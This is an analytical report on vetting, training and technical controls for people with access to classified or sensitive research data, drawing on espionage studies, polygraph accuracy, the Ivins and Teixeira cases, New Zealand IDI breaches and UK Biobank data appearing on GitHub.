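The US Defense Department set up a research centre, PERSEREC, in 1986 after the arrest of John Walker, a Navy radioman who had sold codes to the Soviet Union for 17 years. In a study for the centre of 150 Americans who spied or tried to spy between 1947 and 2001, Herbig and Wiskoff found that 80% had shown at least one behaviour or circumstance that the guidelines treat as a concern.

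| Concern on public record | Share of the 150 spies |
|---|---|
| Relatives or other ties abroad | 44% |
| Debts that made them willing to sell information | 39% |
| Illegal drug use | 27% |
| Heavy drinking | 27% |
| Allegiance to another country or cause | 20% |
| Spending beyond their known income | 18% |
| Gambling | 9% |
| Crimes against people or property | 7% |

The figures come from press reports and other public sources, so they probably understate most of these problems. But the unexplained spending was often a result of the spying, so a check done beforehand could not have found it.

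Herbig and Wiskoff conclude that these problems can't predict espionage on their own, because many loyal people have them too. Nobody knows how many, but a rough calculation shows the difficulty. In 1985, 35 Americans are known to have been spying or trying to, and 4.3 million people held Defense Department clearances. Suppose that all 35 held clearances, and that 80% of them had a recorded concern, as did 20% of everyone else with a clearance. Investigators would flag about 860,000 people, of whom 28, or about one in 31,000, would be spies. Even if there were ten times as many spies as are known, only about one in 3,100 of the people flagged would be a spy.

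Another problem with vetting applicants is that very few people apply for access intending to spy, according to Herbig and Wiskoff, who give no count. Most spies decide later, when opportunity, need and circumstances combine. Of the 150 spies, 41 had recently gone through an upheaval such as a bereavement, a separation or a new love affair, but Herbig and Wiskoff point out that most people have ups and downs in any eight-month period.

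Interviews with spies have the same limitation. In Project Slammer, government psychologists and investigators interviewed 45 convicted American spies for an average of 14 hours each, according to MITRE's *Insider Threat Psycho-social Indicator Research*. They also spoke to 38 relatives, colleagues and others close to the spies. Such interviews can show how a person came to spy, but not how many colleagues had similar personal problems, such as a divorce, and did not spy.

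One of the few comparisons between spies and other cleared staff concerns family ties. Fischer reports in *Espionage by the Numbers* that 39% of 148 convicted spies had foreign relatives, substantially more than cleared staff in general. But in most of these cases the relative played no part in the recruitment, and most of the relatives were in or from friendly countries.

Repeating the investigation did not reliably catch people who were already spying. At least six of the 150 received or kept a clearance while spying. James Hall, an Army warrant officer, passed two reinvestigations despite a lavish lifestyle and conflicting stories about how he paid for it. Reinvestigation partly succeeded in one case, that of David Boone, an Army codebreaker who began spying for the Soviet Union in 1988. In 1990 investigators noticed his debts and took away his access, but they did not realise he was a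 spy, and the FBI did not catch him until 1998.

### Spies who applied as spies, and spies who never applied

A few people join a government to betray it. Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Velazquez in 1983, while she was a graduate student in Washington, and she recruited a fellow student, Ana Montes. Both trained in Cuba in 1985, where they practised taking polygraph tests, and then took up government careers. Montes became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top intelligence official on Cuba and sent reports to Havana for 17 years. An entry check is the right safeguard against someone like her, but she passed it. Herbig judges that she did serious damage, so a few such people may account for a large share of the harm.

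Many other spies never went through vetting for the secrets they passed on. Herbig's study extends the sample to 209 people. The share who held no clearance when they began spying rose from 18% before 1980 to 28% in the 1980s and 43% after 1990. Part of the increase probably reflects prosecutors' growing use of other offences, such as breaking export controls or acting as an unregistered foreign agent, which often don't involve classified material. But 21 of the 62 people without clearances relied on an accomplice who had access. Gwendolyn Myers, for example, transcribed secrets that her husband brought home from the State Department, and the couple spied for Cuba for 30 years. Another 10 relied on secrets they remembered from earlier access.

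Better vetting of applicants would not have covered the accomplices, just as it would not have covered the people who borrowed UK Biobank accounts. It might have stopped the person who let the accomplices in.

### The polygraph example in full

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. In the National Research Council's example, 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, take a test with an accuracy index of 0.90. This means a randomly chosen spy has a 90% chance of looking more deceptive on the test than a randomly chosen loyal employee. The examiners still have to decide how deceptive someone must look to fail.

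| Result | Set to catch most spies | Set to avoid false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |

The stricter setting puts about 200 loyal employees under suspicion for each spy it catches. The more lenient one reduces that to about 20 but misses most of the spies. No setting avoids this trade-off, because the test does not distinguish spies from loyal employees well enough.

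The example also almost certainly overstates the polygraph's accuracy in screening. The council found 57 studies good enough to estimate accuracy, but all of them tested questions about a specific incident, usually a mock crime. Screening questions are vaguer ("Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?"). People can also learn to manipulate their responses, at least in some laboratory conditions, which may be why Cuba gave Velazquez and Montes practice with the test.

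The council accepts that polygraphs may deter some people and prompt others to confess, as long as people believe they work. It advises using a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for action against an employee. Doctors use imperfect screening tests in a similar way, but they usually have a better test to follow up with, and there is no such test for the polygraph.

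Rejecting someone who already knows secrets can also create a threat. Edward Lee Howard was a CIA officer preparing for a post in Moscow when a failed polygraph drew attention to his drinking and drug use. The CIA fired him. He took revenge by spying and fled to the Soviet Union in 1985.

### Scientists who handle dangerous pathogens

In 2008 the FBI concluded that an Army scientist, Bruce Ivins, had carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks. The government then asked whether all scientists who work with select agents should go through a personnel reliability programme.

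NSABB advised against it. The board wanted these scientists to be emotionally stable, have sound judgement and not be vulnerable to coercion, among other qualities. It found some of these qualities very hard to measure objectively and was unsure whether they predicted who would be dangerous. Psychological tests can often detect major mental illness, but NSABB thought it extremely difficult, if not impossible, to identify malicious intent with them. It called credit checks "essentially meaningless" for a workforce that ranges from graduate students to tenured professors, whose finances differ for ordinary reasons.

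NSABB preferred attentive laboratory leaders and colleagues who look out for one another. But its evidence for this approach was largely that experts kept mentioning it in consultations, which is weaker evidence than it demanded for psychological tests. It seems reasonable to ask for less proof of good leadership, though, because it adds little burden and has other benefits.

The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) reports that officials rejected 192 of 31,349 applications, or 0.6%, under the simpler FBI check. The check could be too lax, or universities could be screening out unsuitable people beforehand. The council's committee points out that nobody can tell which without knowing how many dangerous people applied. The appeals are more informative, since 58 of the 192 rejected applicants appealed and 22 won. At least 11% of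 the rejections were therefore overturned, even though the check looks mostly for facts such as convictions.

### Bruce Ivins: records that nobody followed up

The anthrax letters infected 22 people and killed five. Ivins worked at the Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him over the letters.

A court later allowed a panel led by the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff to read Ivins's psychiatric records. In its 2011 report, the panel described a long history of disturbance, including burglaries of sorority houses and an obsession with a former colleague, and concluded that this history should have disqualified him from a clearance. The Army could have learned much of this because Ivins had agreed to let officials see his medical records, but nobody followed up properly.

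According to the panel, the Army failed to use available information when it did not apply a rule that would have excluded Ivins. This does not show that his history predicted mass murder, because the panel already knew the FBI's accusations when it read his file, and it did not study other people with similar histories.

There is also some doubt about whether Ivins was guilty. He never stood trial, and a National Academy of Sciences committee concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores in the letters had come from. The FBI had earlier spent years investigating Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the same institute, before the government cleared him and agreed to a settlement worth about $5.8 million. If Ivins was innocent too, his case shows how easily a troubled history can make someone look guilty.

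### Jack Teixeira: warnings about the misuse itself

Jack Teixeira, a computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted hundreds of pages of classified documents in online chat groups. He received a 15-year prison sentence in 2024.

His first warning signs came before he had a clearance. In 2018 his high school suspended him after a classmate heard him talk about guns and petrol bombs, and the local police later turned down his application for a firearms permit because of it. He still received a top secret clearance in 2021. Refusing him might have seemed harsh at the time, because many teenagers say alarming things and never leak documents. The remarks also gave more reason to worry about violence than about leaks.

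The later signs were much more specific. In 2022 supervisors caught Teixeira taking notes on classified intelligence and told him to stop looking at material he did not need for his work, but he continued. The Air Force inspector general found that several people in his unit knew about this and failed to report it fully to security officials. Had they reported it fully, the leaks might have ended months earlier.

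By then, Teixeira's unit could already see the misuse and did not have to predict it, but mostly ignored it. His case therefore tests vetting differently from that of Ivins, whom the Army could have excluded at entry using his records.

Herbig and Wiskoff describe an even plainer warning. Jeffrey Carney, an Air Force sergeant in Berlin in the 1980s, told his supervisors that he was unhappy and asked them to take away his clearance. He would have been hard to replace, so they sent him to counselling and left him in the job. He spied for East Germany for the next six years.

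### Continuous vetting

If most people who abuse their access turn bad only after they get it, it makes sense to keep checking people once they are cleared. Herbig and Wiskoff argued in 2002 that the government was spending too much on new applicants and too little on people it had already cleared. PERSEREC was then developing an automated system that would regularly search criminal, credit and travel records and prompt a full investigation if something turned up. Herbig and Wiskoff expected it to find more serious problems, sooner and more cheaply, partly because some people left their jobs before their five-year review was due.

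The US government adopted this approach in Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform of its vetting system that began in 2018. Its central element, continuous vetting, replaces the periodic reinvestigations with automated checks of criminal, financial and other records. The Defense Department had enrolled all its cleared staff in an early version by October 2021. By 2009 the FBI had already begun similar checks on a smaller scale, running the names of scientists with access to select agents against its databases about every six months.

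The Defense Department's vetting agency reports that it now learns of arrests and other problems years earlier than it would have under the old schedule. This is an improvement, because someone arrested in the first year after a review might otherwise have kept access for years before anyone asked about it. But most people with a new debt or arrest will never betray a secret, and the agency's results measure how quickly it finds such problems, not how many leaks or acts of espionage the system has prevented.

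Automated checks also detect only what gets into a database. The Defense Department had enrolled its whole cleared workforce in these checks before Teixeira's supervisors caught him taking notes, but no credit bureau or court would have had a record of the notes, so someone had to report them.

More frequent checks could push some people towards crime. Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer at the defence company Northrop, had large debts after his marriage broke down. He feared that his upcoming reinvestigation would reveal them and that he would lose his clearance and job, so in 1984 he tried to sell secrets about stealth aircraft to the Soviet Union, but the FBI intercepted him. People who expect to lose their jobs over debt have a reason to hide it, though one case can't show how often that fear leads to crime.

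### False alarms, discrimination and avoided treatment

Wrongly rejecting a junior clerk harms the clerk but does little harm to the employer, whereas a specialist in a rare virus may be impossible to replace. NSABB feared that stricter checks would drive the best young scientists into other fields and move research to countries with looser rules, which could leave the United States less prepared for an outbreak. It didn't estimate how many would leave. The National Research Council suggested that applicants who find the process unfair might become disgruntled even if they pass, but its committee found no clear evidence that this affects how they behave later.

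Background checks can also turn prejudice into policy. American officials long treated gay employees as security risks. Yet Fischer counts only six people known to be gay among 148 spies, and knows of no case in which homosexuality was a significant factor. The National Research Council also reports some evidence that, in polygraph tests, truthful members of stigmatised groups can show the same responses that examiners expect from liars.

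Foreign birth is harder to dismiss as a risk factor, because naturalised citizens made up 17% of the 150 spies in Herbig and Wiskoff's study but only 3.8% of the US population. The comparison is rough, since the naturalised share of cleared staff may differ from that of the population. Even if the difference is real, barring every naturalised citizen would have excluded only about 25 of the 150 spies over half a century, and it would have turned away a huge number of loyal people.

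Background checks conflict most awkwardly with mental health care. Herbig and Wiskoff report that federal agencies offered counselling to help troubled employees before they became a risk, but employees did not trust the promise of confidentiality. Scientists who work with select agents were confused about the FBI's rule on mental illness. The rule applies to people whom a court or other authority has declared mentally incompetent or committed to an institution, not to those who seek treatment voluntarily or have conditions such as bipolar disorder. A scientist who doesn't know this may avoid seeing a psychiatrist for fear of harming their career.

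The Ivins panel wanted officials to make better use of psychiatric records. That might exclude a few dangerous people, but it also gives everyone else a reason to keep their problems out of the records. Nobody appears to know which effect is larger.

### How much carries over to researchers

Two findings about spies probably also apply to researchers. Serious betrayal is rare, so most people flagged for debt or drinking will be harmless. And people often decide to misuse their access long after they get it, so a single check at entry will miss them.

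Researchers differ from the spies in other ways. Foreign intelligence services recruited some of the spies, and many others offered secrets to a foreign government for money. Most known misuse of research data comes from mistakes and from people bending rules for convenience. This is more like ordinary misconduct at work, such as petty theft or ignoring safety rules, which psychologists have studied far more thoroughly than spying.

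Many employers use integrity tests, questionnaires that ask applicants about their attitudes to dishonesty and sometimes about their past behaviour. Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, combined 104 studies and found a correlation of 0.32 between test scores and misconduct at work, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.42 when employees reported their own misconduct and 0.15 when the information came from employers' records.

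The higher figure may be inflated, because people who admit to dishonesty on one questionnaire will probably admit to it on another. But employers' records miss any misconduct that nobody discovered, which would make the test look worse than it is. The true figure is probably between the two. Integrity tests therefore seem to have some value in predicting common misconduct, but even a correlation of 0.42 would be far too weak to pick out one malicious researcher among thousands. The tests may also make employers complacent. The National Research Council cites a warning from the professional society for workplace psychologists that theft could rise if a company introduces an integrity test and then removes its cameras.

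In two studies, criminal records were a weak guide to conduct and performance at work. *Criminal Background and Job Performance* (Minor, Persico and Weiss, 2018) found that American employers dismissed workers for misconduct slightly more often if they had a criminal record, but only in sales jobs. *Does a Criminal Past Predict Worker Performance?* (Lundquist, Pager and Strader, 2018) found that US military recruits with serious offences on their records were no more likely than others to leave because of poor performance, and were promoted faster. The military had chosen those recruits carefully, so the result may not apply to everyone with a conviction.

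A conviction check would probably exclude few academics, and it would be hard to carry out consistently for a database with users in dozens of countries. A researcher's record with earlier data and laboratories is more relevant and easier to check. NSABB recommends looking up findings of scientific misconduct and speaking to previous employers instead of relying on letters of reference. A data holder could also speak to institutions that had given the applicant data before. These checks would not reveal a first offence, or misuse that the earlier institution never noticed or was still investigating.

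## Training and carelessness: statistical agencies and accidental disclosure

Background checks can't prevent honest mistakes. Statistical agencies that let outside researchers analyse census, tax and school records try to prevent such mistakes by teaching the researchers how to handle data first. They also restrict the researchers to tightly controlled computer systems, which makes it hard to tell how much the teaching achieves.

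### Accreditation in three countries

In Britain, researchers who want to use detailed government records usually have to take the Safe Researcher Training, a course that the Office for National Statistics (ONS) commissioned in 2017. The tax authority, the UK Data Archive and several other data holders require it too. Researchers take a test on the course and sign a declaration, and the UK Statistics Authority lists those it accredits on a public register. Green, Ritchie and Tilbrook report in *Teaching researchers about data protection law* that more than three thousand people have taken the course and test.

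By 2025 there were over 6,000 accredited researchers, according to ADR UK's *Office for National Statistics (ONS)* (2025), but only about 1,900 of them were working on the ONS's 800 or so live projects at any given time. Ten incidents a year would therefore be a misuse rate of 0.17% among accredited researchers but 0.53% among those using the data. Accreditation lasts five years, so some people may first open a dataset long after they took the course.

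The US Census Bureau gives outside researchers Special Sworn Status, which puts them under the same confidentiality law as its own employees. They pass a background check that includes fingerprinting, swear an oath that binds them for life, and repeat their training every year. Anyone who unlawfully discloses the data faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000.

New Zealand's statistics agency, Stats NZ, runs the Integrated Data Infrastructure (IDI), which Schober et al. (2026) describe as a large research database that links individual records from many government agencies. Stats NZ's *Integrated Data Infrastructure* (2017) sets out the conditions for using it.

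| Country | Checks on the person | Promise | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Qualifications or research experience | Signed declaration | Course with a test |
| United States | Background check with fingerprints | Lifelong oath | Repeated every year |
| New Zealand | Referees | Declaration of secrecy and a signed undertaking | Confidentiality course |

### More than a hundred breaches in New Zealand

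The news outlet Stuff found that researchers had broken the IDI's rules more than a hundred times since 2015. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says in its summary of the report that most of the breaches were rounding errors by researchers. Stats NZ officials said that none of the breaches had violated a citizen's privacy.

"Rounding error" here probably means that a researcher failed to disguise a number properly. Slides by New Zealand's Social Investment Agency list the random rounding of counts among the four most common rules for IDI results. Stats NZ's *Microdata Output Guide* (2020) includes a version called random rounding to base 3. It leaves multiples of three unchanged and moves any other count to the nearest multiple of three with a probability of two-thirds, or to the next nearest with a probability of one-third. A true count of 4 becomes 3 two times out of three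 and 6 the rest of the time. The average is still 4, but a reader who sees a 6 can't tell whether the true number was 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8.

Rounding protects people whom a reader could otherwise identify by subtraction. Suppose one table shows that 7 people in a small town receive a disability benefit, and another, which leaves out teachers, shows 6. If the town has only one teacher, a reader can work out that the teacher receives the benefit. If the counts are rounded to multiples of 3, the 7 becomes 6 or 9 and the 6 stays the same. The difference is then 0 or 3, and neither shows whether the teacher receives the benefit.

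A researcher who forgets to round breaks the rule even if the table contains only large numbers. An exact count of 41,212 students endangers nobody, so the officials' statement that no one's privacy suffered is plausible. IAPP's summary calls the incidents "unauthorized access", which is a poor description because the researchers were approved and got the rounding wrong.

More than 1,400 researchers gained access to the IDI from 2018 onwards, so there was roughly one breach for every 14 researchers. This figure is crude because the count of breaches starts three years earlier and one careless person could account for several of them. It is still far higher than NIH's rate of about one violation per 1,000 approved requests for genomic data. New Zealand's researchers are probably no more careless than NIH's, but Stats NZ staff check everything that leaves the system and so see most rounding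 errors, whereas NIH relies on researchers to report their own violations.

A total also omits the most useful details of each breach. In March 2018 the chairperson of the New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties asked Stats NZ for a full list of breaches, in a request published as *Breaches of IDI policy* (Beagle, 2018). He asked which rule each person had broken and why, whether they worked for Stats NZ, how long the breach went unnoticed, and what the agency did about it. Stats NZ released a table in reply. IAPP's summary of the later total lacks these details, so it doesn't show how many errors reached publication or how many people lost access.

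Hafner and colleagues describe the closest comparison, a controlled facility that recorded roughly one incident for every 460 visits. ADR UK's account of the ONS service gives the number of researchers, projects and datasets, but not the number of breaches.

### How rare is malice?

Ritchie and his co-authors have long argued that genuine researchers almost never misuse data maliciously, but do make mistakes and take shortcuts. Green and colleagues write that genuine breaches of confidentiality in research are "vanishingly small", while breaches of operating procedures are "not very unusual". Their first claim covers accidental breaches of confidentiality as well as malicious ones. The evidence about malice specifically is mainly that Ritchie and his colleagues have found no verified case of a researcher re-identifying people for gain.

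The agencies' records, though limited, fit this view. Most of New Zealand's breaches were rounding errors, and none of the deliberate acts that Hafner and colleagues describe in detail at the controlled facility was an attempt to identify someone. But deliberate acts made up nearly a quarter of the facility's incidents, so vetted researchers do sometimes break rules on purpose.

It is less clear that researchers behave well because agencies choose and train them well. Stealing records from the IDI would be difficult. Researchers use it in secure data labs or over a monitored link from their workplace, and they can't download, print or email anything. Only Stats NZ staff can release results, after checking them in two stages. According to *IDI Security policies and audits* (Ryan, 2018), another information request, Stats NZ had 33 data labs and audited them yearly. Thefts might be rare because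 researchers are honest, or because the system gives dishonest ones few opportunities.

With all these controls in place, Stats NZ itself rated the use of IDI data for unapproved purposes as "rare" in 2017.

Green and colleagues also say that breaches of confidentiality are "very difficult to prove", while breaches of procedure are generally easy to prove. If so, the records exaggerate how much more common mistakes are than deliberate breaches. Suppose researchers make 100 procedural mistakes and commit 10 deliberate breaches, and the agency discovers 90% of the mistakes but only 5% of the deliberate breaches. It would record 90 mistakes and, on average, half a deliberate breach, a ratio of 180 to 1 when the true ratio is 10 to 1.

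The claim that genuine researchers do not plan deliberate misuse also depends on who counts as "genuine". Bryan Pesta, a tenured professor, misled NIH about his research on race and intelligence, though he did not set out to expose any participant. If he counts as genuine, then genuine researchers sometimes plan deliberate misuse. If planning to mislead a data holder makes someone not genuine, the claim is true by definition and does not help a data holder decide whom to admit.

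The best test of vetting would be to study a large group of vetted researchers who worked for years with few technical limits. UK Biobank's researchers come close, because until 2024 many could download data to their own institutions' computers, and existing projects could keep those copies afterwards.

### UK Biobank data on GitHub

Scientific journals often ask researchers to publish the computer code behind their results so that others can check it. Many researchers put the code on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Some of UK Biobank's researchers uploaded participants' data along with their code.

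UK Biobank first found such a case in 2022, according to Collins (2026), its chief executive. The researcher removed the data immediately, and UK Biobank reminded all approved researchers not to share data. It then found more cases as journals encouraged more people to publish code. By April 2026 it had issued 110 takedown notices covering 197 repositories and 170 developers.

Drawing on the Guardian's investigation, Rocher and Morley report in *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously* that one of the files contained millions of hospital diagnoses and appointment dates for over 400,000 participants. That is about 80% of UK Biobank participants. The files did not include names, addresses, exact dates of birth or NHS numbers, because UK Biobank removes these before researchers get the data.

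Collins says that only a small proportion of researchers did this, and always unintentionally. The numbers mostly support the claim that the proportion was small. Even if all 170 developers were approved researchers, they would be less than 1% of the more than 20,000 scientists UK Biobank had approved. But some of the developers may never have been approved. Anyone on GitHub can copy a public repository into their own account with a few clicks, often without looking at every file. An approved researcher might also have given the folder to a student or colleague who then published it. Better training for approved researchers might have prevented the original upload, but it would not have reached the people who copied it.

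The number 170 could also be too low. It leaves out any researchers who received no formal notice because they deleted their files when UK Biobank asked, and any data that the searches missed.

There is less evidence about whether every upload was unintentional. Carelessness is the most likely explanation for nearly all of them, because posting stolen data publicly under one's own account would be an odd way to profit from it. But a search of GitHub is likely to miss anyone selling data, since they would try to avoid UK Biobank's notice.

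UK Biobank's record therefore supports Ritchie's view that mistakes are more common than malice, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that malice is extremely rare. Known mistakes involved only a small share of researchers, but they still seem to have far outnumbered known attempts to sell participants' records.

The consequences of a mistake also depended on what the researcher had been given. A tired researcher in a New Zealand data lab might fail to round a table, which could at worst reveal something about a few people. The same researcher working for UK Biobank, with files on an office computer, could have published the hospital histories of 400,000 people through a similar lapse.

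### Could a stranger identify anyone?

Collins and his critics disagree about how dangerous the uploaded files were. The Guardian had matched a volunteer to a record in a leaked file. Collins does not consider this a failure of confidentiality, because the volunteer helped to identify herself by giving the newspaper specific health information. He accepts that the possibility of identification "can never be completely removed", but says that identifying someone requires matching the data with information already known to be about that person.

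Rocher and Morley reply that two easily known facts were enough. They cite research showing that individual records are often unique in datasets with ordinary demographic and health details, even when the datasets are incomplete. They add that the British privacy regulator's guidance treats data as personal if someone could re-identify people using public sources and standard investigative techniques.

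Two facts can be enough to identify someone, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a file gives the month and year of birth of 200,000 women, whose birth dates are spread evenly over 30 years. About 560 of them were born in any given month of any given year. Suppose also that each woman went into hospital once, on a random day in the past 20 years. If a colleague knows one woman's month and year of birth and the day she went into hospital, there is only about a 7% chance that another woman in the file matches both. The colleague could then read the rest of her record.

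The colleague would also need to know that she had joined the study. Suppose only one woman in 20 of her age joined. If the colleague didn't know whether she was one of them, slightly more than half of all matches would be to the wrong woman by coincidence. Another detail, such as the reason for the operation, would rule out most of these false matches.

Rocher and Morley seem to be right that the files could expose people to anyone who knew them moderately well. Collins's point is stronger when applied to a stranger who knows nothing about the participants. But many people post about operations and birthdays online, and Collins advises participants to be careful about what they reveal on social media. UK Biobank has no evidence of anyone being identified against their will, but this is only mildly reassuring, because an employer or former husband who recognised someone would have little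 reason to report it.

Careless handling of data can do harm even if nobody is identified. Rocher and Morley describe how Care.data, a planned database of English patients' records, collapsed in 2016 after privacy concerns led 1.5 million people to opt out of having their data used beyond their own care. Magder and colleagues find that the public is generally less worried about risk than data professionals are. However, most of that evidence comes from studies of secure environments, and people may feel differently about files that researchers can take away.

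### Does training change what researchers do?

The Safe Researcher Training deliberately leaves out a detailed account of data protection law, which worries some of the organisations that require the course. They ask how researchers can obey a law they haven't been taught, and they want to stop anyone who breaks it from pleading ignorance.

Green and colleagues reply that this approach assumes researchers weigh the penalty for misuse against the profit. They say there is no substantive evidence for it and a great deal of psychological evidence against it. They also think threats do harm, because a course that dwells on fines and prison suggests to researchers that they are distrusted by the data holder, which needs their cooperation if something goes wrong. The course instead teaches what safe behaviour looks like and how the procedures protect researchers from breaking the law by accident.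 When it discusses consequences, it concentrates on losing reputation, funding or access to data.

Teaching the procedures makes sense given the mistakes agencies record. A researcher who knows the maximum prison sentence but not the rounding rule can still release unrounded tables. A short section on the law would not obviously do harm. Some data holders think researchers would at least remember from it that the law matters, and nobody seems to have tested whether it makes researchers less cooperative.

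The evidence for the course's own approach is thin too. Several organisations teach it in slightly different ways, and Green and colleagues report broadly similar test results across them. This suggests that the material works about equally well with different teachers, but a test at the end of a course doesn't measure whether people will remember to round the figures in a table months later, when they are working to a deadline.

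Training also does more for some kinds of carelessness than for others. It can supply missing knowledge. Green and Ritchie note that most academics learn a lot about ethics and consent, but far fewer get practical training in managing and sharing data safely. In their history of the Five Safes, they also list "the human fondness for short cuts" as something training can't remove. Elsewhere, Ritchie has judged training effective against people who bend rules for convenience. Both can be true, since a course may persuade someone not to photograph a screen but can't make the secure system faster.

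Written guidance alone may do even less. Magder and colleagues say that researchers who download files rarely get guidance on what their results might disclose, and that there is no evidence that they read it when they do.

UK Biobank's experience with GitHub suggests that reminders have limits. In 2022, UK Biobank reminded every approved researcher not to share its data, and then kept finding data online. Uploads may have been fewer than they would have been without the reminder, since more researchers were publishing code by then. But the people who uploaded data by accident probably knew the rule and didn't notice that the data were in the folder. UK Biobank has since built a tool that researchers must use to check their code before publishing it, which deals with this problem more directly. It has also made training compulsory and now searches code repositories every day, so it will be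 hard to tell which of these changes helped.

UK Biobank could test whether training reduces uploads of its data to GitHub, because GitHub records when each file was added. It could count new uploads per month before and after it introduced training, and check whether researchers who had already taken the course made fewer of them. The dates of the takedown notices aren't enough for this, because they show when UK Biobank acted, not when someone uploaded the data.

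The best evidence that a message can change how people treat sensitive records is still the study of hospital employees, in which same-day warning emails sharply reduced repeat offences. But an email about what someone did that morning is very different from a course taken months earlier, so the result supports quick, specific feedback more than classroom teaching.

Statistical agencies could test their courses quite cheaply. Several organisations teach the Safe Researcher Training, so the ONS could compare how often each organisation's former students later submit results that break the output rules. The comparison would be imperfect, since the organisations may attract different kinds of researcher.

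A randomised trial of a refresher course would be better. Suppose 20% of researchers make a mistake in their next set of results, and the refresher cuts this to 15%. With about 900 people in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so the ONS's 1,900 active researchers would be just enough. The staff who check the results already look for these mistakes and would not need to know who had taken the refresher.

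## Technical limits on what researchers can take or do

Training asks researchers to be careful with sensitive data. Technical limits reduce what they could lose, publish or sell if they are not.

### Less detail and added noise

The simplest limit is to give researchers less data. UK Biobank removes names and exact dates of birth, and limits other details that could identify someone indirectly. It leaves out rare occupations, blurs the faces in brain scans, and gives a home's location only to within a one-kilometre square, or a ten-kilometre square where few people live. A researcher who needs to know which participants had managerial jobs can get a yes or no for each person instead of a job title.

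Removing details from data protects participants no matter who gets the file, so it helps against careless, off-purpose and malicious use. But some data can't be trimmed this way, such as genetic sequences, which are unique to each person and much less useful if blurred. UK Biobank considers the risk small, because identifying a participant would require a second copy of the sequence with a name attached. It still advises participants to be careful about joining other large genetic databases, which might hold such a copy.

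UK Biobank relaxed this limit as the resource grew. At first, a project received specific datasets for the question it had proposed. In 2016 and 2017, UK Biobank began to allow exploratory projects, which could receive broader sets of data. That probably helped researchers find things they weren't looking for, but a single project's copy could then expose far more about each participant.

A holder can also add random errors to the data or results. New Zealand's random rounding is a simple version. The formal version, differential privacy, limits how much any one person's record can affect the results. Adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any given result by a factor of at most *e*^ε, where the holder chooses ε. For a count, the holder can achieve this by adding a random number drawn from a Laplace distribution, with an average size of 1/ε.

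With ε = 1, the error in a count averages one person. A count of 2 might come out as 1 or 4, while a count of 41,212 would hardly change. But someone who asks the same question many times can average the errors away, so the ε of each answer counts towards a total. To keep the total at 1 over 100 answers, each answer must have an ε of 0.01, which raises the average error to 100 people. Such counts would be useless for studying a rare disease. UK Biobank's oversight committee lists differential privacy among the methods it wants outside experts to study, not among those already in use.

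### Keeping the data in one place

PHG Foundation's *What the UK Biobank data exposure should mean* points out that there is little effective oversight once researchers have their own copies of the data, because they can duplicate the files and combine them with others. A secure research environment avoids this by never giving them copies. The oversight committee expects this to end the accidental uploads to GitHub, since researchers with no participant files on their computers can't publish them along with their code. This argument is convincing for new projects, but not for copies that institutions already hold.

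In comments to the Science Media Centre, Luc Rocher favours going further, using platforms such as OpenSAFELY, where researchers send their code to the data instead of receiving a copy. In principle, this prevents researchers from looking up a neighbour's record, because they never need to open individual records.

Every such system still has to let something out, or researchers would have nothing to publish.

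| Limit | Misuse it addresses best | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Less detail | Identification by anyone who gets a copy | Researchers can misuse the details that remain |
| Added noise | Working out one person's record from published figures | Researchers can still draw false or harmful conclusions about groups |
| Secure research environment | Lost laptops, forgotten copies, files passed to colleagues | Someone can lend a login or photograph the screen |
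| Blocked downloads | Copying of the original files | Records can leave in files that the block doesn't cover |
| Output checks | Results that expose a person, by mistake or on purpose | Checkers can miss them |

### Checking a table with two people in it

Suppose a researcher studying a rare muscle disease asks to take this table out of a secure environment.

| Town | Patients | Average alcoholic drinks per week |
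|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 15 |
| B | 18 | 6 |
| C | 30 | 8 |
| All three | 50 | 7.56 |

The two patients in town A have 30 drinks a week between them. If one has 4, she can work out that the other has 26. Anyone else who knows both patients learns that at least one has 15 or more.

A checker whose facility requires at least ten people in each row would reject the row for town A. If only that row is deleted, a reader can still work out its figures by subtracting the other towns from the total. Town A has 50 − 18 − 30 = 2 patients, who have (50 × 7.56) − (18 × 6) − (30 × 8) = 30 drinks between them.

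One solution is to recalculate the total without town A, which gives 48 patients and an average of 7.25. UK Biobank recommends this method to its researchers. Another solution is to merge towns A and B into a single row of 20 patients with an average of 6.9, which keeps everyone in the analysis. But if an earlier paper from the same data gave the figures for town B alone, a reader could subtract them and recover the figures for the pair in town A. A checker who looks only at the new table would not notice this.

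UK Biobank also tells researchers to suppress very small numbers, or to round them to a multiple of at least five. But until April 2026, nobody checked that results followed this rule before they left the platform.

### Fixed rules or expert judgement

Data holders disagree about how much discretion checkers should have. Under fixed rules, checkers never release a table with fewer than, say, ten people in any cell. Researchers know what to expect, and software or new staff with little training can apply the rules.

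A minimum number of people per table cell can be too strict for some tables and too lenient for others. A cell of two in a national survey may endanger nobody if no reader could know who took part. But a table showing that all 40 apprentices at a named factory failed a drug test would pass a minimum of ten, even though it reveals every apprentice's result. Similarly, if one of the twelve companies in a sales total accounts for 95% of it, the total nearly reveals that company's sales, and the checker can't tell from the table alone that one company dominates.

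The alternative is to treat the rules as a starting point. Both the researcher and the checker learn how results can expose people, and the researcher may argue for an exception. Checkers approve low-risk results, such as most regression coefficients, unless they see a specific problem. But a researcher who wants to release a detailed table has to show that it is safe. In some versions, checkers can also reject results that would take too long to check, which encourages researchers to request only what they need.

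Judgement seems better than fixed rules for a secure environment with expert users, partly because pointless refusals irritate researchers, and irritated researchers are more likely to look for shortcuts. But a persuasive researcher may talk a tired checker into a bad decision. Fixed rules are the only practical choice for a website that produces tables on demand.

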